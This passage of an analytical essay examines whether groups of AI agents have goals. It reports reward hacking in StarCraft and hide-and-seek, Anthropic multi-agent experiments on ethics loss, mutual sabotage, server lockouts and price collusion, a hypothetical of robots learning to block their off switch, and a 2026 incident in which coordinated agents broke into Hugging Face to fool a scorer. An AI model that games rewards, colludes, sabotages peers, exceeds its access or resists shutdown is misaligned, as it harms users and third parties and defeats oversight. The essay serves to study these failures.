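The example also suggests that outcome-directed behaviour is more likely in teams that are still learning. Suppose the owner replaces B with a robot that always cleans. If training has ended, A goes on pushing dirt into a corner that the camera can now see, and the pair scores 3 when it could score 4, so it fails a perturbation test. If training continues, A's numbers change and it starts cleaning again. A trained pair would also fail if the camera were moved, while a pair that was still learning might find another blind spot. Kenton and colleagues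 similarly found that, for single programs, the training process passes their test for agency but the finished program usually does not. Teams that keep learning while in use therefore deserve more caution, whatever we decide about their goals.

### Real teams that exploited their rewards

Researchers have reported real cases that resemble the cleaning robots. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their makers, including several that involve teams. Most of the accounts are told first-hand for the first time.

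In the StarCraft challenge, a separate learning agent controls each unit in an army. To make learning easier, the designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, counting damage to shields as well as health. The shields of one race, the Protoss, recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work, says the agents learned to wait for the shields to recover and then damage them again instead of destroying the enemy. This exploit seems to require every unit to hold back, since any unit that destroyed the enemy would end the rewards.

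Jakob Foerster describes another exploit in the same challenge. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought fairly well. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought their own agents were learning to fight. The reward was a reasonable measure of success in battle, but the researchers had wanted their own agents to earn it. They fixed the problem by changing what happens at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if the designers had penalised the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as an exploit of the reward rather than of the simulator.

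The closest match to the cleaning robots comes from PAIRED, a method by Michael Dennis and colleagues for generating varied training tasks. One program sets tasks for two learners. That program and the first learner both earn more reward the further the first learner outscores the second. This reward was meant to produce tasks that were hard for the second learner but possible to solve. In a robot-control version, the program set tasks by pushing on the learners' joints, and it appeared to push much harder on the second learner. The researchers never fully worked out how it told the two apart. The first learner may have helped by returning to positions that identified it.

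Dharna and colleagues chose these anecdotes because they were surprising. The anecdotes show that trained teams can exploit a flawed reward, but not how often this happens. The StarCraft and PAIRED experiments are also several years old, though the collection is recent. The problem takes a different form in language-model agents, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments on teams of these agents.

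The StarCraft cases are weak evidence of persistence. Dharna and colleagues say the agents found the boundary exploit after the designers had repaired the shield rewards, which would suggest that the team of agents looked for another exploit when the first stopped working. But Foerster says the boundary exploit appeared in the first experiments, without the specially designed rewards, so it is unclear which exploit came first.

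A hide-and-seek experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues is better evidence. The hiding team first learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, because the playground had no edges. The researchers added edges and penalised the agents for going beyond them. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through the outer walls so that the seekers couldn't use them, and the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes to get into the hiders' shelters. Fixing one flaw did not stop the agents from learning to exploit others. The rewards and the learning process are enough to explain this behaviour without a shared plan inside either team.

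### Swarms whose robots do not know the goal

In the cleaning example, the team reward is calculated while the robots are learning, but many robot swarms never calculate one. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (Shtossel and Kaminka, 2026) defines a cooperative swarm as a group of limited robots that "share a common goal". The paper's robots search an arena for items and bring them back to a base, and the swarm's performance is the total number of items returned. But no robot has access to this total. The robots can't sense the whole arena, may not be able to communicate, and often have very little memory (2 kilobytes in one popular model).

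Shtossel and Kaminka write down a team reward that all the robots share, but call the model "a purely theoretical abstraction". They use it to work out what reward each robot should learn from. When a robot is about to collide with another, it chooses a way to avoid the collision and measures how long that takes, *C*, and how long it can then work freely, *P*. A robot that learned to maximise *P* − *C* might save itself time by delaying its neighbours, so this reward does not generally serve the swarm. Shtossel and Kaminka therefore give each robot a modified reward, with a penalty that grows with the number of other robots. The modified reward approximates the robot's difference reward and depends only on the robot's own measurements of time.

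The designers therefore use the common goal to choose rewards that should lead to many collected items if each robot maximises its own. *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (2021) also derives the robots' objectives from a goal for the group. It builds a model that predicts the swarm's performance from how many robots are in each kind of local situation, then turns the most promising situations into objectives for the robots. When the task was to gather together, each robot's objective was to have at least one neighbour. The robots learned to form small clusters, which satisfied this objective, although the designers' goal was for the swarm to gather.

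### How a swarm chooses a site

Swarm engineers also say that a swarm decides. In the standard problem, called best-of-*n*, a swarm must agree on one of *n* options. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole?*, gives the example of honeybees choosing among possible sites for a new nest. Each site has a quality, which depends on such things as its volume and height above the ground, and a cost, such as its distance from the old nest. The swarm has decided when a large majority favours one site. If the majority is too small, some bees may get lost when the others move.

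A robot needs to do only three things to take part. It explores a site and estimates the site's quality. It then returns to a shared area and broadcasts its opinion for a time proportional to that estimate, so other robots hear about better sites more often. Before going out again, it applies a decision rule to the opinions it has heard. Under the voter rule, it adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, while under the majority rule, it adopts the most common opinion among its neighbours.

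Valentini defines a collective decision as a choice that, once made, cannot be traced to any individual agent. The definition only rules out tracing the choice to a single robot, so it does not require realism about groups, though it may sound realist. His framework explains the choice through what all the robots do together. Moen would accept that kind of explanation, although these robots, like the termite-inspired builders, do not act strategically.

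Because each robot follows simple rules, engineers can predict the swarm's behavior without simulating every robot. They use macroscopic models, also called mean-field models, which describe only what share of the swarm holds each opinion and how fast that share changes. These models assume a very large swarm, so engineers need to check them against real swarms.

In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) studied 50 small robots on a floor of red and blue tiles. In one task, the robots had to agree on which colour was more common. Each robot stored only one opinion at a time, and its estimates were often badly wrong. The researchers compared their equations with computer simulations and with 24 experiments on the real robots. Basic equations reproduced the general pattern, and equations that included details of the robots' design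 closely matched the simulations. The real robots followed the same trends, with small differences that the researchers attribute to factors such as robots getting stuck at the edge of the arena.

### A swarm that goes back to the wrong site

A simplified version of such a model shows how a swarm can persist in a mistake. Suppose a swarm is choosing between sites A and B. Let *x* be the share of robots that favour A, and let *q*A and *q*B be the sensors' scores for the two sites. Robots broadcast in proportion to the score of the site they favour, and a robot that hears another copies its opinion.

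A gains a supporter when a robot that favours B hears one that favours A, which happens at the rate (1 − *x*) × *x* × *q*A. A loses a supporter when the reverse happens, at the rate *x* × (1 − *x*) × *q*B. Subtracting one from the other gives

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*q*A − *q*B).

If A has the higher score, its share keeps growing. Suppose that A is the better site, but the sensors misread both sites, scoring A at 0.5 and B at 0.9. The swarm starts evenly divided and moves towards B. After ten units of time, the engineers reset some robots so that 80% of the swarm favours A.

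| Share favouring A | At the start | After 5 units | After 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| After the reset | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |

The swarm goes back to the wrong site, B, because B's supporters broadcast for longer, so B gains robots faster than it loses them. No robot has compared the two sites, since each one stores a score only for the site it currently favours, and no robot registers that the engineers stepped in. An observer might well still say that the swarm wants B and is resisting correction.

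This is collective-level misalignment with outcome-directed behaviour, as defined earlier. The swarm reliably reaches a result nobody wants, and it passes a perturbation test. Yet the group has nothing that looks like a goal, and it is hard to find one in the members either.

The engineers can also use the equation to predict which repairs would work. Changing the robots' opinions would only delay the result, but recalibrating the sensors would reverse it. If they corrected the scores to 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B at the end of the first run, the swarm would be evenly divided again after ten units of time, and about 98% would favour A after another ten. So "the swarm goes wherever the scores are highest" would be a much better guide to its behaviour after a repair than "the swarm wants B".

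Swarms can recover from a reset like this when the sensors are right. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (2022) reports that a swarm using this type of rule reached the best option even when it started from a consensus for a worse one. The simplified equation can't reproduce a recovery from complete agreement, because at *x* = 0 or *x* = 1 no agent broadcasts the other opinion, so nothing changes.

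A different local rule can change how the swarm responds to the same reset. Under cross-inhibition, which resembles the way honeybees choose a nest, a robot that hears a conflicting opinion becomes undecided, and only undecided robots adopt new opinions. Let *a*, *b* and *u* be the shares that favour A, favour B and are undecided. A simple model is then

d*a*/d*t* = *q*A*au* − *q*B*ab* and d*b*/d*t* = *q*B*bu* − *q*A*ab*.

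With the same faulty scores, a swarm that starts evenly divided again settles on B. But if the engineers reset it to 80% for A and 20% for B, it stays with A, because A has enough supporters to silence most of B's before they can spread their opinion.

The two swarms would have the same record up to the reset, and "the swarm wants B" would fit both, but only one would go back afterwards. Zakir and colleagues report the general pattern behind this difference. Swarms whose robots copy opinions directly always have one stable result, while swarms that use cross-inhibition can have several and may settle on the worse option because of where they start.

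Macroscopic models can also hide why a swarm goes wrong. Zakir and colleagues found that the same mathematical term can represent stubborn robots that never change their opinion, robots that sometimes pick up an opinion directly from the floor, and attackers who alter messages on the way. If the two options were close in quality and robots copied opinions directly, a small influence of this kind could stop the swarm from agreeing. With one option 92% as good as the other, the swarm split about evenly when 5% of updates came from such an influence and about three quarters of those favoured the worse option.

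An engineer can ignore the difference between a stubborn robot and an attacker when predicting the swarm's behavior, but not when fixing the swarm, because replacing a robot won't stop someone from intercepting messages. Zakir and colleagues caution that the equivalence holds for the swarm as a whole and may hide differences that matter in small swarms or in swarms spread out over an area.

### What engineers say they mean

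Some engineers say outright that their goal talk is approximate. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, statements such as "country A wants X" are usually meant as approximations, but can still help us understand the world and predict what will happen. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, which discusses how to design large groups of learning programs, is similarly careful about insects. It says that an individual insect learns little or nothing, but that over evolutionary time the species functions "as if" the different types in a colony had "learned" their jobs, and it attributes this apparent learning to natural selection. The passage is a clear example of a theoretical fiction because it gives both the as-if description and the process that explains it.

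Other engineers build goals in explicitly. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) describes the belief–desire–intention design, which researchers have used for decades. Such an agent stores its beliefs, goals and commitments in separate components. If its goal is to book a flight from Amsterdam to Paris, it can check whether a plan serves that goal and give up when it has tried every sensible option. "The agent's goal" then refers to a part of the program that someone can read. These agents fit List and Pettit's conditions rather well, and a group of them that kept a shared record of its commitments might too.

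Dignum and Dignum contrast this design with current agents based on language models, whose intentions people have to infer from their actions. They consider this a practical weakness. A language model might book a sensible flight one day and a badly timed one the next because it is cheaper, and nothing in its structure guarantees a link between its aims and its actions. Dignum and Dignum worry that such agents have too little explicit goal structure for anyone to verify what they will do. They therefore treat the lack of an inspectable goal as a reason for more concern, which is almost the opposite of the reassuring argument.

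Even careful engineers use the phrase "the group's goal" for different things, as the two worked examples illustrate:

| | Cleaning robots | Site-choosing swarm |
|---|---|---|
| What the designers want | A clean floor | The better site, A |
| What the system responds to | The camera's score | The sensors' scores |
| What the group brings about | Hidden dirt | A move to B |

When everything works, these agree, and using one phrase for all of them does no harm. Misalignment begins when they differ. If an engineer then says "the swarm's goal is to find the best site", the sentence describes the top row and will mislead anyone who uses it to predict where the robots will go.

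### What the instrumental use of goal talk concedes

An engineer who calls a group's goal a useful fiction accepts that the group may have no beliefs or desires, but still uses the pattern in its behaviour to decide how to change that behaviour. In the StarCraft case, nobody had to settle whether the team really wanted to keep its enemies alive before repairing the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe the same attitude in a contest based on the game NetHack, where many agents stayed near the entrance of a dungeon and killed easy monsters for points. They write that the agents did not know anyone disapproved, and that the failure lay in using the score as a stand-in for progress.

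Using goal talk instrumentally also doesn't justify every prediction that a real goal would support. The site-choosing swarm will return to B after a reset. But like a thermostat, it has nothing that represents its off switch, so engineers have no reason to expect it to defend itself.

However, training can select actions for their later effects even when the finished robots cannot. Suppose that people sometimes switch the cleaning robots off during training, and that the team scores less when they do. If the robots sometimes happen to park in front of the switch, they will score more on those occasions, and the training software will make them park there more often. They could learn to block the switch without representing the switch, the people or the score. This outcome is hypothetical, but it would result from the same process that taught them to hide dirt. An inspector looking for a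 wish to survive would again find only a table that gives parking a higher value than the alternatives.

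## Controlled experiments on groups of language-model agents

The cleaning robots' aims could be read from a small table of numbers, but a language model's aims are much harder to read from its weights. Researchers who study groups of language-model agents therefore rely mainly on comparison. They give the same task to one copy of a model and to a group of copies, and check whether the results differ. Since the model is the same in both conditions, a difference suggests that the interaction between the copies matters. If a single copy of the hospital's model would keep a patient in but the group sends her home, the managers can't attribute the decision to the model alone.

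A group and a single agent are rarely perfectly comparable, because the group's members usually have their own instructions and the group may do far more work. A difference between the two also doesn't show what kind of problem the group has. The group may be causing harm that no member intended, it may keep returning to a result after someone intervenes, or its behaviour may simply be the sum of what each member is trying to do.

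### One model alone and in an organisation

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a large comparison of this kind in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and trains them to follow a published set of principles called Claude's constitution. They wanted to know whether Claude still follows the constitution when several copies work together.

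The researchers wrote 12 tasks in which the most profitable course is not the most ethical one. In ten of them, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client, and each case resembles conduct that an American federal agency took action against. One client is a bank that wants to earn more from lending. Its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. The other two tasks involve writing software. One program recommends news articles, some of which are fake. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

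In the consultancy, each member of the organisation had a role, such as cost analyst or web searcher, and communicated with the others by email. The single agent received the list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its report. Another model graded every proposal for its business value and for how well it followed the constitution. For the two software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs and measured the results.

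With Claude Opus 4.1, organisations averaged higher scores on business goals and lower scores on ethics than single agents. In one example from the bank case, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested fairer loans. An organisation proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing documents to justify this to regulators.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets full marks for ethics, which explains part of the gap. But leaving out refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Human raters who did not know the source of each proposal also found the single agents' proposals more ethical, with an average score of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for the organisations' proposals.

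The transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager agent split up each task, and an agent responsible only for financial projections considered nothing else. Agents with broader roles raised ethical concerns, but the others ignored their emails and later stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

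Each agent had a small job and a reason to write to whoever would help with it. This explains why the group dropped the members who objected and finished the proposal anyway, without assuming that the group had a goal of its own. The client set the profit target. The organisation lost a restriction that the same model usually observes when it works alone. This looks more like unintended harm than persistent pursuit of a goal despite obstacles.

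Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with between 3 and 16 agents and different lines of communication, and found that the gap in ethics scores between organisations and single agents did not depend strongly on the structure. Replacing the members with copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, changed the gap much more. The table shows how much lower organisations scored on ethics than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

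| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |

A fictionalist can point to the consultancy and sepsis results, where better members nearly removed the problem. In the news task, however, the newer model made single agents and organisations more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. Some models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in organisations. Organisations of GPT-5-mini agents were often worse at business than single agents, partly because they failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, a model behaves well alone and worse in an organisation.

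### What a group knows and what it can find

A group can also go wrong when every member wants the right answer. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts of their own that should have led the group to choose the better one.

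A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, worse than a coin toss. People make the same mistake in meetings when they discuss what everyone already knows and don't press the point that only they know. In the hospital, the one agent that has read that a patient lives alone may mention it once and then vote with the rest.

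A group that had all the facts in a shared document would probably choose the better candidate, so the description that these groups "wanted" the worse one would fail once the agents shared information that way.

Groups can also do better than separate agents, but this too is easy to overinterpret. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, along with a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. For comparison, it assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with only 12 in common.

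However, the group generated about 27 million tokens (fragments of text), while the independent agents generated 6.5 million. The group therefore found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. The independent agents had to search the core code, but roughly half of the group's finds were outside it. Counting only the core code, the group found about five flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis.

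Through interacting, the agents built tools for themselves and specialised in different kinds of flaw, which Hammond and colleagues would call an emergent capability. But all 45 agents had the goal in their instructions, so it did not emerge from the interaction.

### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic also tested what happens when the members' goals conflict. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared server, and assigned each copy a different new programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each of several Claude models.

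With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, and some locked the others out of the server. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some episodes one agent first locked the others out and later reversed the lockout. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to step in.

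Each agent persistently found new ways to finish its own job, but the group as a whole had no target, since no result could satisfy all three sets of instructions. Someone who saw only that the program never settled in a new language might say that the system "wants to stay as it is". An operator could test this by removing two of the agents. If the third then finished its work, the apparent resistance would have been a result of the agents' conflict. Anthropic does not report a comparison with a single agent, though a single agent would have had no other agent to sabotage.

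Moen's account of strategic members fits this experiment well, particularly a few episodes in which Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest over which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It was choosing the procedure to get the result it wanted, much like the agenda setter in Moen's committee.

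A realist could reply that the group's procedure did constrain its members, because the losing agents accepted the result and stopped following their own users' instructions. The truce might be a small step towards a group that makes decisions. It also left two of the users without what they had asked for.

### Acting alike and settling on conventions

Copies of one model often do the same thing in the same situation, which can look like coordination. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they sent it up to 30 requests a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

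Each agent was only looking after itself, like Searle's picnickers running for shelter, though the agents' actions might look like a coordinated attack. The harm was unintended, and the agents' shared habits explain it.

Agents can also settle on a habit that none of them had at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game in randomly chosen pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see a record of its last five games. Its instructions did not mention a wider population, and it got no reward for agreement beyond the current pair. Even so, all the agents in groups of 24 came to use the same letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

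Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference in their first game. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias. A realist about collective goals might hope that this is a preference belonging only to the group.

Their data on a simpler game, with only the letters M and Q, suggest a different reading. After one record of two failed games, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. When M and Q were swapped in that record, it chose Q only 45% of the time. If the agent had no preference between the letters, the two figures would be about the same. So individual agents did favour M, but only once they had a history of play, which they got by interacting. The hospital could make a similar mistake if it tested each discharge agent only on its first patient.

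Once a letter has won, the group keeps using it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this was by adding agents that always used the other letter. The whole group switched only when there were enough of these agents, and overturning a favoured letter took more of them. Since either letter is stable once it has won, the group would not tend to switch back, unlike the site-choosing swarm that returned to the wrong site after a reset.

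The agents in this game had a reason to match their partners, but those in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) did not. Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions, A or B. Then one agent at a time saw all the others' current opinions and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree (Öz, *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026).

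For nearly all the models, one formula gives the probability that an agent chooses A:

*P* = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

Here *m* is the share of agents that favour A minus the share that favour B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents favour A, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, an agent that chooses again picks A about 55% of the time. That is less than 60%, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 3.75, the agent picks A about 82% of the time, and the majority grows. The change from shrinking to growing happens at β = 1.

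For a group to agree completely, the majority force β must be at least roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of agents, so larger groups need a stronger force. For most models, however, β falls as the group grows, and above some size agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group they studied. These are all old models, and the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents take to agree was measured in a single run.

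The formula treats A and B alike, so if somebody switched most of the agents from A to B, a group with a strong majority force would be expected to settle on B. Such a group would pass a perturbation test that only requires it to return reliably to agreement, but not one that requires it to return to its original choice. A single number that describes how each member responds is enough to predict this.

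De Marzo and colleagues say in a footnote that they use human-like language as an abstraction and do not mean that AI has a mind, so their talk of goals is openly a fiction. De Marzo told Öz that the study found one of the basics of cooperation but did not show agents cooperating on complicated work.

A group that agrees so readily may agree on something bad, a concern raised in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, also by De Marzo and colleagues. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, that study counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default position, and finds that conformity can drive a population to the opposite position. This is a limited definition of alignment, because a model's default may be bad. But conformity could still matter in a hospital, where an agent that would keep a patient in if asked alone might discharge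 her after seeing that most other agents favour discharge.

### Sellers that match each other's prices

In a Bertrand game, firms that sell the same product compete on price. Customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to about what the product costs the sellers. Anthropic put three to eight agents in such a game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit.

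When the agents could message each other privately, they started to collude almost immediately without being told to, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a group that passes a perturbation test. After someone closed one route to high prices, the sellers apparently found another. But Anthropic does not report the prices or the number of runs, and identical prices alone don't prove collusion. If the wholesale price is 10, sellers who all charge 10 have matching prices because competition has worked, while sellers who all charge 15 have probably avoided competing. A more revealing test would force one seller to undercut the others, then check whether they retaliate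 and whether the old price eventually returns.

Even if the sellers passed that test, their separate goals could fully explain their behavior, because high prices make each of them richer. Both a fictionalist and a competition regulator can accept all of this, and the regulator would be no less worried about the customers.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes an experiment in which Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a common objective. Private communication could lead some agents to pursue conflicting goals, even though nobody had told them to collude, and this made the group perform worse. Agents that discussed colluding did not always do it, so someone who read only their messages would overestimate how much they colluded.

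### Groups that decide differently in a different order

Giving a group a common goal doesn't ensure that it acts as one agent. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes to the shared code but adopted few of them, often because the changes conflicted with one another. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes adopted. Naming one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad. In every case, "the team wants to build a game" accurately summarized the instructions but would not have helped anyone predict how the team would work.

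An apparent group goal can be even more fragile than this. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a committee that approves or rejects loans. One model plays all four members: a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. Each member reads the application and everything the earlier members wrote, and the last one decides. The researchers ran the same 5,760 invented applications through the committee several times, changing only the order in which the members spoke.

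| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

The committee approved the fewest applications when the risk manager came first and the most when the data scientist did. With the smallest model, at least 3,400 applications got a different answer under the strictest order than under the most generous one. A bank that had seen only one order might say that its committee wants to lend or wants to avoid risk, but either description could be wrong if an engineer changed the order.

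In Bajaj and colleagues' figures for order effects, the range of approval rates falls from 59 percentage points for the smallest model to about 22 for the two larger ones. This doesn't support their argument that larger models make such problems worse. The applications are artificial and the models are old, so the size of the effect in current systems is unknown.

The order cannot matter if the members judge each application separately and another copy of the model combines their opinions. When Bajaj and colleagues tried this, the smallest model's committee became more consistent but nearly useless to a lender, because it approved 98.3% of all applicants, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. The larger Llama model approved 81.7% and still distinguished between good and bad risks.

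Moen could explain much of this by pointing to whoever sets the order, since someone who wanted fewer loans could put the risk manager first. But an engineer might choose the order for convenience, without knowing that it mattered. A committee that changes its decisions so easily is unlikely to resist correction, so there is less reason to worry that it will persistently pursue a goal. It can still do a great deal of unintended harm. The bank might reject thousands of people it would have approved under another order, and a routine software update that changed the order could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

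## What the 2026 Hugging Face attack shows about collective goals

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents organised itself without being asked. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 agents found a way to write to each other, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, investigators could compare what the group did with its members' private reasoning, which nobody can do with a committee of people.

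### What the investigators could see

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and together they made up over 70,000 messages and files.

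The investigation covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data was from July 7 or later. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the resulting summaries may exaggerate how coordinated the attackers were. That matters here because exaggerated coordination would make a crowd look like a single agent. The investigators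 themselves at first made the same mistake, taking "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a phase of some collective project. It was part of an agent's name.

### A false belief about the scorer

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program and a known flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Some tasks are impossible, though the designers didn't intend this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and according to OpenAI's technical report, these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

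On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

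The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked. The investigators had their analysis agents label the motives of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour on July 11, allowing more than one motive per attacker.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
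| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective, or returning a favour | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. The analysis also labelled each attacker's main motive, which was understanding the scorer for around 60% of them and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions, but adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had the correct flag.

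### Division of labour

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent this successor a file of notes. The successor then handed out hundreds of jobs, and agents that took one often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. Agents also developed conventions, using "HOLD" to ask others to wait, "VETO" to block a plan, and "owner" for the agent responsible for a piece of shared equipment.

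The investigators' figures suggest that the agents were organized more loosely than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a "new boss" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor that Axios calls the new boss sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew rapidly when one agent posted a breakthrough, another reproduced it, and hundreds stopped their other work to follow it up.

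The conventions sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file stopped replying, a teammate looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, heard no objection and took over. The owner thanked it on returning. But another agent proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to object. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent had ignored requests to pause. After an agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, though only 19 had published the necessary keys by the end of July 13.

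### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information. Wijk and colleagues saw "a number of cases" in which the agent crashed or ended its own run. One agent volunteered to try to trigger a restart and report back. It never reported back, and the others warned against repeating the attempt.

Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. Many volunteers also thought their task was already lost, because they had seen the flag in a way they expected the scorer to punish. One such volunteer agreed to an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told the volunteer that it had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds. The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it apparently decided to keep its promise. An agent with a very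 large budget also hesitated, then reasoned that its chances were probably close to zero anyway.

Others declined. The agent that had first proposed one series of experiments prepared its own version, but shortly before finishing its task it decided that the risk to its result outweighed the likely benefit and removed the experiment.

### Talk of a swarm

According to OpenAI, the agents sometimes described themselves as a "swarm" or "collective". The last row of the table comes closest to a count of these cases, but it also includes agents that only wanted to help a peer or return a favour.

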